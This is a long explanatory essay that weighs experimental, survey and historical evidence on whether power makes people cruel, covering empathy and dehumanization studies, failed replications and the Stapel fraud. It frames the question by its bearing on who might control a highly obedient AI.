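# Does power make people cruel? The psychological and historical evidence, and what it implies for who controls aligned AI

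## What the claim says and how it can be tested

In its plainest form, the claim that power makes people cruel means that people who gain control over others become more willing to make them suffer. Greek philosophers linked power with abuse in the fifth and fourth centuries BC, and psychologists began to test the link in experiments in the early 1970s.

The idea has recently gained practical importance because engineers might build obedient AI, meaning artificial intelligence that reliably does what its controller intends. Such a system would carry out a cruel instruction as competently as a kind one. If one person or a small group commanded a highly capable version, everyone else's prospects would depend on the controllers' character and on how power affected it over time. Nobody has ever held that kind of power, so the nearest evidence comes from experiments, surveys of managers and the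 record of past rulers.

### Acton's remark

Most discussions quote the English historian Lord Acton: "Power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely." The sentence comes from a private letter about how to write history, dated April 5, 1887, in the *Acton-Creighton Correspondence*. Acton had written a critical review of a history of the papacy by Mandell Creighton, an Anglican clergyman who also edited the journal that was to publish the review. According to First Things' *Power and corruption*, Creighton printed the review but objected in private.

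Creighton thought historians should presume that popes and kings had done no wrong. Acton wanted the opposite presumption, growing stronger as the power grew, because no court had ever tried these people: "Historic responsibility has to make up for the want of legal responsibility." In a less famous line, he wrote that "Great men are almost always bad men," even when they have only influence, and more so once authority has corrupted them. The letter therefore makes two claims, that bad people rise and that rising makes them worse. Acton also hedged with "tends to", which later writers sometimes drop, as Guinote (2016) does in *How Power Affects People*, a review of the psychological research.

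### Four explanations

If powerful people do treat others worse on average, one explanation is that power changes them. Tobore (2023), in *On power and its corrupting effects*, defends a strong version of this view, in which power makes people less empathetic and more entitled, and leads them to demean those below them. Tobore argues that anyone who employs a vulnerable domestic worker could easily become abusive if they faced no consequences.

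Alternatively, power may release dispositions that people already had and were keeping in check. In *Interpersonal Power*, Sturm and Antonakis (2013) allow that power can both change its holder and give people freedom to express themselves. The management researcher Tyler Sabey prefers the release account. In *Why power makes people bolder* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2026), he compares power to caffeine, which strengthens whatever would normally be there. If he is right, power should make some people kinder. Guinote describes an experiment in which power made people who keep a tally of favors more selfish and people who attend to others' needs more generous.

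A selection effect is also possible, meaning that the powerful already differed from everyone else before they had power. Ruthless people may want power more, or be better at getting it.

The last explanation is that winning and keeping power may itself reward harmful acts, even when the ruler's character is ordinary. Bueno de Mesquita (2007), in *Leopold II and the Selectorate*, argues that rulers do what keeps them in office. A ruler who depends on a few backers does best by paying them well, and risks losing office by spending money on everyone else.

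All four could be true at once, but they call for different remedies. Choosing leaders carefully would address a selection effect but do little about power that corrupts whoever holds it. The four also lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | If a coin toss decides who gets power | If researchers follow people as they rise | If one ruler governs two populations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power changes people | The powerful group behaves worse on average | Behavior worsens after they gain power | Harshness grows in both places |
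| Power releases dispositions | Kind and unkind people move further apart | Early differences widen | Harshness appears where nobody can restrain the ruler |
| Selection effect | No difference | Those who rise were harsher from the start | Harshness in both places from the start |
| The struggle for power | Little difference unless someone threatens the position | Harm clusters around contests for position | Harshness appears where it helps the ruler stay |

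The coin toss, or random assignment, makes the two groups alike on average before the experiment begins, so any reliable difference afterwards must come from the power. To tell whether power changes people or releases dispositions they already had, researchers must also measure those dispositions beforehand. In *Cheating at the Top*, Kim and Guinote (2021) measured the dominance (the tendency to be forceful and get one's way) of 141 students a week before randomly assigning them powerful or powerless roles. Across their five studies, dominance predicted dishonesty more consistently than power did, which favors selection, at least for cheating.

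Researchers can't randomly assign people to real careers, so they have to follow them over time. A survey that measures personality and power on the same day cannot show which came first. In *People with disagreeable personalities*, Anderson, Sharps and colleagues (2020) measured students' personalities and, about 14 years later, their power at work. The selfish and combative students had done no better than the rest. In *Longitudinal Bidirectional Associations between Personality and Becoming a Leader*, Asselmann, Holst and Specht (2022) used a long-running German survey to compare 2,683 people who became leaders with 33,663 who did not. Years before promotion, the future leaders were already more extraverted, more willing to take risks and more trusting, for example. Their personalities then shifted further, both before and after promotion. This is evidence for both selection and change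 in ordinary traits, but not in cruelty.

Comparing one ruler's treatment of different subjects holds the person constant. Leopold II was king of Belgium from 1865 to 1909 and, from 1885 to 1908, the personal owner of the Congo Free State. Living conditions improved under him in Belgium, while in the Congo he ran a brutal tyranny. A fixed character alone can't explain the contrast. Bueno de Mesquita attributes it to institutions, because Leopold needed broad support in Belgium but only a few backers in the Congo. Racism is an obvious rival explanation, but he replies that Mobutu Sese Seko, a later Congolese dictator of the same race as his subjects, also depended on few backers and governed in much the same way. The case does not rule out release, however, because Leopold was also free to do things in the Congo that Belgian institutions would have stopped at home.

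### Callousness, cruelty, sadism and dehumanization

"Cruel" covers several things that we need to distinguish when weighing the evidence. Callousness is weak concern for others' suffering, without any wish to cause it. Cruelty is knowingly causing suffering, whether for gain, for revenge or for its own sake. Sadism is taking pleasure in others' suffering. *Sadism and Personality Disorders* distinguishes a direct form, in which the person inflicts the pain, from a vicarious form, in which the person enjoys watching someone else inflict it. Dehumanization is seeing people as less than fully human, for instance as animals or objects.

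A prison governor who turns off the heating in one cell block in January could have several motives. He may want to save on fuel and give the prisoners no thought, which is callousness. He may know how cold they will be and do it to break a hunger strike or to get back at a man who insulted him, both of which are cruelty. He may enjoy watching them shiver on camera. Or he may believe that people like that don't feel the cold as he does, a belief that could accompany most of the other motives. The cells are equally cold in every case, but different things would make him stop. Cheap fuel would persuade the governor who was saving money to turn the heating back on, but not the one who enjoys watching.

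Psychologists study these tendencies as dark traits: psychopathy, narcissism, Machiavellianism (cynical, calculating manipulation) and sadism. *Everyday Sadism as a Predictor of Rape Myth Acceptance* contrasts the lack of empathy and remorse in psychopathy with the pleasure that drives sadistic aggression. The review *Psychopathy and Sadism* reports that emotional insensitivity is more closely associated with sadism than most other psychopathic traits are. According to one model, people who barely react to others' fear can more easily learn to enjoy causing it. But a callous person need not be sadistic. Common laboratory measures, such as how much money someone keeps or how well they read a face, provide evidence about selfishness and callousness but are poor evidence about sadism.

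### Power, status and personal control

Power here means control over things other people need or want, or over what happens to them. Some scholars define it as influence instead, but Guinote points out that whether influence succeeds depends partly on how willing the other person is to go along.

Status is the respect a person gets from others. It often comes with power, but a retired judge may have plenty of status and no power. A prison guard may have little status despite having a good deal of power.

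Personal control is freedom from other people's influence. *Ups and Downs* (Leach, 2018) calls this "power to", as distinct from "power over" others, and notes that gaining control over others does not necessarily increase a person's own freedom. Experiments often mix the two. In *From Power to Action* (Galinsky, Gruenfeld and Magee, 2003), "managers" had authority over subordinates, but the managers' decisions also set their own bonus, and the researchers conceded that they could not tell which kind of control had produced the results. The distinction matters because, according to Kim and Guinote, aggression and exploitation are more common among people who feel they control others, but not among people who merely feel autonomous.

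### How researchers study power

*Rival or comrade?* (Feenstra, Oedzes and colleagues, 2022) collected 339 studies of how power affects people's attitudes and behavior toward others. Researchers created the power themselves in 82.3 percent of the studies and measured power that participants already had in 16.5 percent. Most of what psychologists know about these effects therefore comes from ordinary people, often students, who felt powerful for perhaps an hour.

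One way to create power in an experiment is to assign roles. Galinsky and colleagues told 32 people that a leadership questionnaire would decide who managed a Lego-building task, but they assigned the roles at random. The manager would direct the work, evaluate the builders and divide a $15 bonus. Before the building began, everyone played one hand of simulated blackjack, and 12 of 13 managers took a risky extra card, compared with 11 of 19 subordinates. The researchers acknowledged a weakness in their method. People might act boldly as managers because they think managers are supposed to, or because planning the task distracts them.

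So for their next experiment they used the power recall task, now the most common laboratory method. Half the participants wrote about a time they had power over someone, which the instructions explained as controlling whether that person got something they wanted, or being in a position to evaluate them. The others wrote about a time when someone had such power over them. Both groups described what happened and how they felt. To reinforce the effect, the first group then divided lottery tickets between themselves and another participant, while the second group guessed how a powerful person would divide them. During this part, an irritating fan blew at each participant's chair. Of those who had recalled having power, 69 percent moved the fan or turned it off, compared with 42 percent of the others.

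The task is easy to run, and all participants do the same kind of writing. But it gives no one actual power beyond those lottery tickets, and psychologists disagree about whether it works.

Studies of real positions compare managers with their subordinates, or senior managers with junior ones. The power is real, but the comparisons are subject to selection effects. Questionnaires ask people to rate themselves on statements such as "Others know it is better to let me have my way", an item from the dominance scale that Kim and Guinote used. They are quick but depend on honest answers. *Sadism and Personality Disorders* warns that surveys may understate sadism because people are reluctant to admit it.

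### Effect size, replication and publication bias

An effect size measures how big a difference is. The most common one, d, is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which is roughly how far individuals typically are from their group's average. In one of Kim and Guinote's surveys, employees with power averaged 3.50 on the seven-point dominance scale and employees without it averaged 3.18. The standard deviation was about one point, so d was 0.31. The groups overlap a great deal at that size. The average employee with power scored higher than about 62 percent of those without it, where 50 percent would mean no difference.

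Researchers also ask whether chance could have produced a difference. By convention, they call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce a gap at least that large less than 5 percent of the time. Small studies can pass this test narrowly. In the blackjack experiment, the result would not have been significant if one more manager had declined the card. Replication therefore matters. Another team repeats the study, ideally with many more people, to see whether the effect returns.

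Publication bias is the tendency for positive results to be published more often than null ones. It distorts findings most when studies are small. With 30 people in each group, a difference is significant only if d is at least about 0.52. If the true effect is 0.2, every significant result in the expected direction will be more than twice the true size, and if journals publish only those results, their average will be too. Detecting an effect of 0.2 reliably takes nearly 400 people per group.

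### The approach/inhibition theory

Most of the experiments test a theory that Dacher Keltner, Deborah Gruenfeld and Cameron Anderson published in 2003. It builds on the idea that people have two motivational systems, an approach system that responds to rewards and opportunities and an inhibition system that halts behavior and directs attention to danger. Powerful people have more rewards within reach and fewer people able to interfere with them, so power should activate the approach system. They should feel better, notice rewards more, think faster and less carefully, and act with less restraint. People without power face more threats and punishments, so they should be more anxious and watchful, and act more carefully.

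Some of the theory's predictions come close to cruelty, though none predicts it directly. Keltner and his coauthors expected powerful people to see others more as means to their own ends and to behave more often in socially inappropriate ways. They also expected powerful people's behavior to follow their personalities more closely, as the release explanation holds, and they thought accountability and threats to a person's position would change all these effects. In a third experiment by Galinsky and colleagues, people who had recalled having power acted more in a shared-resource game, whether acting meant taking from the common fund or giving to it.

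Sabey's analysis of more than 400 studies, with nearly 270,000 participants, broadly supports the theory. According to the W. P. Carey School of Business, it links power to helping and speaking up as well as to aggression and sexual harassment, and emotion explains more of these effects than thought does. The German survey fits the theory less well, because its new leaders became less willing to take risks after promotion. Guinote keeps the approach system but doubts that powerful people mainly seek pleasure. She argues that they pursue whatever goal is most prominent at the time, usually one that belongs to the job, and neglect the rest. On this view, a manager who overlooks an employee's distress may just be thinking about a sales target.

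## Experiments on empathy: taking another's view and feeling another's pain

Psychologists distinguish cognitive empathy, which is working out what another person sees, knows or feels, from emotional empathy, which is feeling something in response. A manager who does nothing about an employee's distress may have failed to notice it, or may have noticed it and not felt much. A con artist may be very good at the first kind of empathy and have little of the second. If power weakens either kind, that is evidence that it makes people callous, but it does not by itself show that it makes them harm anyone.

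### Drawing an E

The best-known experiment on power and cognitive empathy comes from *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* (2006), by Galinsky, Magee, Gruenfeld and Ena Inesi. Fifty-seven students did the power recall task. The researchers then gave them a marker and asked them to draw a capital E on their own foreheads as quickly as they could. An E that looks right to the person drawing it is backwards to anyone facing them, so the researchers took it as a sign that the person hadn't spontaneously considered how things looked to others.

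Of the students who had recalled having power, 33 percent (8 of 24) drew the E so that it was readable from their own point of view, compared with 12 percent (4 of 33) of those who had recalled lacking it. So the finding depends on just 12 people who drew it that way. Two thirds of the first group still drew an E that other people could read.

Next, the researchers tested whether power makes people forget that others don't know what they know. Forty-two students imagined having a bad meal with a colleague at an expensive restaurant that the colleague's friend had recommended. The colleague then e-mailed the friend that the place was "marvelous, just marvelous". The students knew this was sarcasm, but the friend had no way of knowing. Students who had recalled having power were more likely to think the friend would notice the sarcasm, a large effect (d = 0.77). The pattern was similar in a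 companion experiment.

In the paper's last experiment, which came closest to studying emotion, people who had recalled having power made more mistakes than a control group when naming the emotions on photographed faces. In a questionnaire study, people who felt more powerful described themselves as less inclined to take others' perspectives. All the results were consistent, but the samples were small.

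### Repeating the experiments

Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues (2016), in *Many Labs 3*, repeated the e-mail experiment with 2,969 people, at 20 universities in the United States and Canada and online. The project was mainly designed to test whether ten known psychological effects change over the academic semester, and the team asked the original researchers for materials and advice. The effect of power almost vanished (d = 0.03, 95 percent interval −0.04 to 0.10), and the interval excludes any effect large enough to matter in practice.

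Participants rated how sincere the friend would think the message was, with higher numbers meaning more sincere. In 2006 the powerful group averaged 3.74 and the powerless group 4.84. In the repeat, the powerful group averaged 3.75 and the powerless group only 3.80. So the 2006 result had depended on powerless students being unusually good at remembering what the friend didn't know, and in the larger sample they were no better than the powerful students.

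The students may have been bored, rushed through the half-hour session of unrelated tasks, and never felt powerful. They did pay enough attention to produce a strong Stroop effect (people are slower to name the color of the word "red" when it is printed in blue), with a d of 0.88. Ebersole and colleagues also found that people who wrote longer essays about power showed no larger effect of power. Neither check proves that the essays made anyone feel powerful. But if the task needs special conditions to work, it is a poor guide to what real power does.

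FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, an entry in an online catalog of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the 2006 paper and marks it as failed, but that attempt is the e-mail study, which did not involve drawing an E. Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017), in the conference poster *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, reran the forehead experiment in person and then tried adapted versions online with American and British participants. Results leaned in the predicted direction among the online Americans but not in the other two groups. Overall, the odds ratio was 0.85, with a 95 percent interval from 0.55 to 1.33.

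An odds ratio divides the odds of an outcome in one group by the odds in another, so a ratio of 1 means no difference. In 2006, the odds of a self-facing E were 8 to 16 in the powerful group and 4 to 29 in the powerless group, and dividing the first by the second gives about 3.6. Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk don't specify in their summary which group's odds they divided by which. If they divided the same way, the top of their interval would mean that power raises the share of self-facing Es from 12 percent to about 16 percent. If they divided the other way, the largest effect within the interval would raise the share to about 20 percent. Both figures are well below the original 33 percent.

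The interval therefore rules out an effect as large as the original estimate, but not a modest effect, no effect, or a small effect in the opposite direction. The 2006 estimate was also very imprecise. Its interval, calculated from the same counts, runs from roughly 0.9 to 14, so a modest true effect could have produced both results. Power may influence how people draw the letter, but the experiment doesn't establish that it does.

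The evidence conflicts on how well powerful people read emotions. *The Role of Social Power in Neural Responses to Others' Pain* (Ma, Wu and Zhang, 2019) cites some studies in which they were worse at recognizing feelings from faces and voices, and others in which they were better.

### Listening to a stranger's story

Emotional empathy is harder to study because it requires someone to be upset. In *Power, Distress, and Compassion*, Van Kleef, Oveis and colleagues (2008) asked 118 American undergraduates to recall an event from the past five years that had caused them great suffering. Pairs of same-sex strangers then sat about two feet apart and took turns telling each other about these events for about five minutes, while sensors recorded their heartbeats. Nearly a third of the stories concerned death or terminal illness, and others were about breakups, divorces and quarrels with friends.

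In this study, the researchers measured how powerful each student generally felt, but did not give anyone power. Before the conversations, the students rated statements about their relationships, such as "I can get others to do what I want", and the researchers added up the ratings.

When a speaker's distress was one standard deviation higher, listeners with low scores reported about a third of a standard deviation more distress themselves, and their compassion rose by nearly as much. Among listeners with high scores, the speaker's distress made no detectable difference to either feeling. Milder stories don't explain this, since two people who rated the recordings without knowing the hypothesis judged that the high scorers had, on average, heard slightly more intense ones.

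Van Kleef and colleagues then looked for the reason. High scorers had started out in a better mood, but adjusting for that changed little. High and low scorers judged speakers' distress about equally well, though neither group was especially accurate. The correlation between how distressed speakers said they were and how distressed listeners thought they were was 0.22 for high scorers and 0.24 for low scorers. But high scorers were less interested in getting to know the speaker or becoming friends, and speakers felt less connected to them. When the researchers adjusted for the wish to be friends, the low scorers' emotional response disappeared too. People seem to have felt a stranger's pain to the extent that they wanted a relationship with the stranger.

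This is the most lifelike experiment of the group, because the suffering was real and the sufferer was in the room. But it can't show what power does to people, as the researchers acknowledged. People who feel powerful may already have more friends, or may be more cheerful and not want to spoil their mood. The high scorers felt less compassion even before anyone had spoken. The average score was 5.19 on a seven-point scale, with a standard deviation of 0.93, so even a student one standard deviation below average scored above the midpoint. The experiment therefore compared students who felt fairly influential with students who felt very influential, and none had formal authority over each other. The difference in distress was only just significant, and nobody seems to have published a direct replication.

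Later studies using photographs had similar results. *The Effect of Power on Empathy for Pain*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Cambridge, describes two studies in which people looked at pictures of a hand receiving painful injections. Those who felt more powerful responded with less empathy. Again, these studies measured people's sense of power rather than assigning it. *Exploring the Effect of Social Power on Empathy for Pain*, a conference poster by Luo and Schnall (2023), also of Cambridge, reported lower empathy among powerful participants across five studies, which probably include the two in the thesis. The effect depended on participants' personalities, as the release explanation predicts.

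### Brain responses

People may not know how much empathy they feel, or may not want to admit that they feel little, so some researchers have studied the brain instead. The most widely reported of these experiments is *Power changes how the brain responds to others* (2014), by the Canadian researchers Jeremy Hogeveen, Michael Inzlicht and Sukhvinder Obhi. It is about motor resonance, the slight activation of a person's own movement system when they watch someone else move. Obhi told the Rubin Museum in an interview that this was the obvious experiment to do, because social psychologists had already found that powerless people mimic powerful people more than powerful people mimic them.

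According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Power Can Literally Go to Your Head*, researchers randomly assigned participants to write one of the two power recall essays or a neutral one about what they had done the day before. While participants then watched a video of a person squeezing a rubber ball, the researchers used magnetic pulses through the scalp to stimulate the part of the brain that controls movement. The size of the response showed how ready that part was to act. People who had written about having power showed less resonance than those who had written about lacking it.

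Random assignment makes this stronger evidence of cause than the conversations between strangers. However, the person in the video was squeezing a ball and wasn't suffering, so the result is about mirroring movements, and its connection to compassion is a guess. *Being richer makes us worse people study says* (2014), in The Varsity, a student newspaper at the University of Toronto, reported that scientists recommended repeating the experiment with a larger group. No one appears to have published such a repeat.

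Ma and colleagues had 38 Chinese students do the power recall task and then view photographs of hands and feet in painful or harmless situations while scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity. Pictures of pain produced a distinct response about a fifth of a second after they appeared, and another after about half a second. Power did not significantly change either response, and both groups rated the pictures as about equally painful. The powerful group showed a somewhat larger response within the first 160 milliseconds, but the difference fell just short of significance and was similar for painful and harmless pictures. After seeing the data, the researchers had also changed how they measured that early response.

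With 19 people per group, only a difference of about d = 0.66 or more would have been significant, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The researchers called it underpowered. They also assigned participants to groups alternately instead of at random, and had no neutral group. Independent raters found the essays about having power far more powerful in tone than the others, but those ratings had almost no relation to how powerful the writers said they felt, which is more worrying for the method in general.

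*Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* (Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues, 2022) describes in its introduction a similar experiment from 2021 that found the reverse. People who had recalled having power showed a stronger response to pictures of pain than people who had recalled lacking it. Of the three brain experiments, one found a reduced response to movement, one found no effect on the response to pain, and one found an increased response to pain.

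Several of them also compare a powerful group only with a powerless one, so researchers can't tell which of the two has changed. Galang and Obhi included a neutral group when they measured the balance of activity between the left and right sides of the front of the brain. The powerless group differed from the neutral group, but the powerful group did not. That measure isn't empathy, but some apparent effects of power in the empathy studies may likewise be effects of remembering what it's like to be under someone else's control.

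It is also uncertain whether these signals measure empathy. Varnum, Blais and colleagues (2015), in *Social class affects neural empathic responses*, found that people of higher social class, which is related to power but distinct from it, showed a weaker brain response to faces in pain but described themselves as more empathetic. Varnum and colleagues suggested that these people may not realize how little empathy they have. But the brain response may instead be a poor measure of empathy. A 2024 systematic review by Almeida and colleagues gives some support to that reading, because it found no significant association between people's empathy scores and the electrical responses recorded in such tasks.

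### Attitudes to violence

In *The impact of power on implicit attitudes toward violence*, Guo and Yun (2026) tried to connect power and empathy to a measure closer to harm, people's attitudes toward violence. In their first experiment, 146 Chinese students did the power recall task, rated how sensitive they felt to others' emotions and then took an Implicit Association Test, a computer task in which people sort words as quickly as possible. Someone who associates violence with bad things will sort faster when words like "assault" share a key with words like "horror" than with words like "smile". The bigger the gap in speed, the higher the score.

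The powerful group rated their own empathy at 4.14 out of 7, compared with 5.33 for the powerless group. On the violence test, the powerful group scored 0.99 and the powerless group scored 1.25. Both groups were strongly negative about violence, but the powerful group was less so. In a statistical model, lower empathy accounted for about 0.10 of that 0.26 gap. But the researchers did not manipulate empathy separately, so the model can't show that lower empathy caused the difference.

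These effects are suspiciously large. The d for empathy was 1.45, meaning that the average powerless student reported more empathy than about 93 percent of the powerful ones. Yet the d for how powerful the students felt was only 0.55, which is strange if feeling powerful is what reduced their empathy. The essays may have affected empathy in some other way. Describing being controlled by someone else could well have made students feel tender toward others for a few minutes, and there is no way to check this without a neutral group.

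Their second experiment, with 178 students, replaced the essay with a word search containing terms such as "authority" or "helpless". The difference on the violence test shrank to d = 0.41, and it appeared only among students who had scored low or moderate on a questionnaire about concern for others. Like Luo and Schnall's results, this fits the idea that power releases a disposition people already have better than the idea that it corrupts everybody.

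Yun also co-wrote a 2014 paper that linked feeling powerful to less negative reactions to violence, so the basic pattern has appeared more than once, but the research teams overlapped. No independent group seems to have repeated the 2026 experiments. Participants in those experiments had no opportunity to hurt anyone, and sorting words a fraction of a second faster is very different from approving of violence.

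### Does weaker empathy lead to harm?

Using these experiments to argue that power makes people cruel assumes that people with less empathy do more harm. *The (non)relation between empathy and aggression* (Vachon, Lynam and Johnson, 2014) pooled many earlier studies and found a correlation of only about −0.11, so differences in empathy accounted for roughly 1 percent of the differences in aggression. Guo and Yun describe the link as robust, but this is one of the papers they cite for it. Even if power does reduce empathy, we shouldn't expect that alone to make people much more aggressive.

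Perspective-taking has a better record as a predictor of kindness. In *Epidemiology of compassion*, Addiss, Richards and colleagues (2022) reviewed 82 studies and found that people better at taking others' perspectives were more compassionate in 80 percent of the tests. But 87 percent of the studies relied on people's descriptions of themselves, and people who claim one virtue often claim another. The E task also measures whether people take another's view unprompted, not whether they can. And understanding others can serve bad ends. A blackmailer has to know what his victim fears, and a sadist gets no pleasure from pain he doesn't notice. If power dulled people to others' suffering, it would make them more callous, but perhaps less capable of sadism.

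Caspar and colleagues tested the last step more directly, because their participants could hurt someone. Forty people took part in pairs. One lay in a brain scanner and watched live video of the other's hand. On each trial, this "commander" could order a third party to give the hand a real, mildly painful electric shock, and earned a little money for every shock. The third party was either a person or a robot. In another condition, the participant in the scanner only passed on the experimenter's orders.

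The researchers compared the scans with those from an earlier experiment, in which people had pressed the button themselves. Commanders showed weaker activity in some regions that earlier research had linked to empathy and social perception, although a broader measure of the brain's response to others' pain did not differ significantly. The number of shocks they ordered also did not differ significantly from the number people had delivered themselves. But the comparison included only about 55 people from two separate experiments, so the researchers could have missed a fairly large difference.

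Many commanders ordered few shocks, although each refusal cost them money. The researchers had to leave 12 of the 40 participants out of the brain analysis because those 12 had ordered fewer than five shocks in each condition. Commanders weren't significantly more willing to order shocks when a robot delivered them than when a human did. In a second experiment, which used electrodes instead of the scanner, commanders responded more strongly to the victim's pain when a robot had carried out their order than when a human had. But the shocks were mild, the sums were small, and the victim was a fellow volunteer who would swap roles with the commander, which rarely happens to a ruler.

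### Needing others less

If powerful people do respond less to others' feelings, it may be because they have less need to. An employee who misjudges the boss's mood may suffer for it, while a boss who misjudges an employee's mood usually won't. On this view, power leaves people's capacity for empathy intact but removes a practical reason to use it. That would explain why Van Kleef's high scorers could recognize distress as well as anyone but took little interest in the person feeling it. It would also explain why, in the negotiation research that Van Kleef and colleagues cite, powerful people did respond to an opponent's emotions when doing so served their own goals.

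This account is kinder to powerful people, but it's not very reassuring about extreme power. A manager still needs staff to stay, and a politician needs votes. Someone who needed nothing from anybody would have no reason to consider others except concern for them. The evidence that power's effects depend on personality suggests that some people would have plenty of that concern and others very little.

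Alternatively, powerful people may be better at keeping themselves calm. Van Kleef and colleagues measured how much each listener's heart rate rose and fell with breathing, which tends to increase when people regulate their emotions. As speakers became more distressed, this variation increased in high scorers but not in low scorers. Staying calm need not be callous, since a surgeon who shared every patient's panic would struggle to treat them. But calm alone does not explain why the high scorers also felt less compassion. The heart-rate result also disappeared when the researchers adjusted for how much listeners wanted to befriend the speaker, so the study can't separate composure from indifference. Giving listeners a chance to help at some personal sacrifice might separate the two, because a composed person would still have a reason to help.

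## Experiments on seeing others as less than human

People may notice someone's distress and still not care much because they think that person's inner life is shallower than their own. If power encourages this kind of dehumanization, powerful people might find it easier to do serious harm.

Many psychologists follow Nick Haslam in distinguishing two forms of dehumanization. Animalistic dehumanization means seeing people as lacking the qualities that separate humans from other animals, such as civility, self-restraint and maturity, as when a colonist thinks of the local people as savages. Mechanistic dehumanization means seeing them as lacking warmth, feeling and initiative, as when a general thinks of his soldiers as chess pieces.

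### Making painful decisions about other people

In *Power increases dehumanization* (2011; online 2010), the Dutch psychologists Joris Lammers and Diederik Stapel tested the link between power and seeing others as less human. Powerful people often have to make decisions that hurt others, and Lammers and Stapel argued that seeing those people as less human makes the decisions easier to live with. For example, a finance minister who cuts disability benefits may feel less distress if he doesn't picture the recipients too vividly. Jarrett (2010) reports in *Power leads us to dehumanise others* that the researchers thought powerful people who didn't dehumanize others "would be overcome by the pain and suffering that result from their decisions".

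In their first study, 102 students answered questions about how powerful they felt, such as how much their opinions affected other people's. They then read about Aurelia, a poor, fictional country with a South American-sounding name. Students who felt more powerful rated its inhabitants as less civilized and more childish. But the researchers only measured feelings of power and didn't manipulate them, so something else could explain the link. A student from a rich family, for example, might both feel influential and look down on poor foreigners.

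The second study used the power recall task. Some students wrote about having power over others, while a control group wrote about a trip to the supermarket. Most of the empathy experiments lacked a neutral group like this. The students then considered a plan to move Aurelian slum dwellers to an undeveloped part of the country, against their will if necessary. Those who had recalled having power were more likely to support the plan and rated the Aurelians as less civilized and more childish.

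In the third study, 50 students played the role of a senior surgeon, a junior surgeon or a nurse and chose between two treatments for a fictional 56-year-old man with an abdominal growth. One treatment was more effective but more painful. Students in higher-ranking roles chose it more often, and the senior surgeons rated the patient as more passive and less sensitive, which is the mechanistic form of dehumanization. If the roles were equal in size, each had about 17 students, and a difference between any two roles would need a d of about 0.7 to be statistically significant.

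Lammers and Stapel suggested that harming people can lead someone to dehumanize them, as well as the more commonly assumed reverse. In both the eviction and the surgery studies, the students' decisions statistically accounted for most of the link between power and dehumanization, which would fit students making a harsh choice and then lowering their opinion of the people it affected. However, the researchers didn't randomly assign anyone to make a harsh choice, so the statistics can't rule out that students who already thought little of the Aurelians were readier to evict them. The decisions also left some of the link unexplained, and the researchers acknowledged that power might increase dehumanization for other reasons.

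Governments do clear slums by force, so the eviction plan comes closer to real abuse of power than anything in the empathy experiments except the electric shocks. But supporting it on a questionnaire has no consequences. The surgery study has little to do with cruelty, because the painful treatment was the more effective one and choosing it may have been the kindest thing to do. Most patients would rather have a surgeon who concentrates on the growth than one overcome with pity.

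### Stapel's fraud

In September 2011, Tilburg University dismissed Stapel after three of his students accused him of making up data. According to Meisner's 2014 University of Vienna thesis, *Die Auswirkungen des Betrugsfalls „Diederik Stapel“ auf die Wissenschaft*, Stapel said that assistants had collected the data in schools, but when Tilburg's rector tried to contact the schools, Stapel had to admit that they didn't exist.

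Committees at the three universities where Stapel had worked then examined his 137 publications. Levelt (2013), who chaired the Tilburg committee, reported that 55 papers were fraudulent and another 10 showed serious evidence of fraud. Retraction Watch's *No academic post for fraudster Diederik Stapel, after all* reports 58 retractions.

The foreword to the committees' final report, reprinted in *Whistleblowers in the Netherlands, Flawed science* (2013), states that none of Stapel's co-authors were accessories to the fraud. That clears Lammers of wrongdoing, but an innocent co-author can still publish false data that someone else supplied. The committees also complained of "sloppy science", meaning poor methods, in some papers that weren't fraudulent.

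In October 2011, before the committees had reported, Lammers wrote on his university web page that he had collected the data for all the papers listed there himself, or had personally overseen their collection. He added that he was unsure about one article, which he had left off the list. Univers' *All research done by Stapel under scrutiny* (2011) compared his list with Stapel's publications and found that the missing article was about power and income, not dehumanization. So Lammers appears to have vouched for the dehumanization data.

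His assurance doesn't settle the matter, because Meisner's table of 47 retracted papers includes one by Lammers and Stapel dated 2011. The table gives no titles, so this may well be a different paper, but if so, the journal retracted one that Lammers had apparently either vouched for or not yet listed. This evidence doesn't establish whether the committees cleared *Power increases dehumanization* or found fault with it, so it is safest to give its results little weight unless independent researchers find the same thing. *Social and Personal Power* defends another of the pair's papers after a replication with mixed results, but that paper is about stereotyping.

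### Giving students unequal roles

In *Less power = less human?*, Gwinn, Judd and Park (2013) of the University of Colorado Boulder reported two experiments that didn't involve Stapel or his data. They put students in pairs and gave the partners unequal roles. About 300 students took part, according to ProSocial World's *More power leads to more dehumanization*, and the researchers assigned the roles at random. The partners cooperated on a mock hiring task in one experiment and competed in a bargaining game in the other. Afterwards, they rated each other's personalities.

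*More power leads to more dehumanization, says study* (Medical Xpress, 2013) reports that in both experiments, students in the more powerful roles attributed fewer "uniquely human" traits to their less powerful partners. This is better evidence than the Aurelia studies because the students had met the people they were rating, the roles gave them some actual power, and the result appeared in both a cooperative and a competitive setting.

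The word "dehumanization" makes the result sound worse than it is. Researchers in this field take a list of ordinary personality traits, measure how much people think each one distinguishes humans from other animals, and then check whether participants rate someone lower on the distinctively human traits. Suppose people think that being conscientious sets humans apart but being energetic doesn't. A manager who gives an assistant 5 out of 7 for energy and 4 for conscientiousness has described a less "uniquely human" person than a manager who gives 4 for energy and 5 for conscientiousness. Yet both managers may like their assistants equally, and neither has to think of them as an animal. Most parents would rate their four-year-old very low on maturity and self-restraint, but would still risk their lives to save the child.

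The ratings could also have accurately reflected how people behaved in their assigned roles. Making the final decision in a hiring task gives someone more chances to show judgment and responsibility than assisting does. If managers rated assistants as less thorough, they may just have been describing what they had seen in the previous half hour. The result could still matter, because real managers may misjudge their staff in the same way for years, but they would be misjudging competence more than humanity.

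It is also unclear whether power changed the powerful students at all. The students with less power may have come to see their partners as more human, or both partners' views may have shifted. "We don't know whose perception is being affected," Gwinn told CU Boulder (2013). Pairs with equal power would provide a baseline for distinguishing these possibilities. Lacking power can also affect how people see themselves. In other experiments, people who felt powerless rated themselves as less human and expected both powerful people and outside observers to see them that way.

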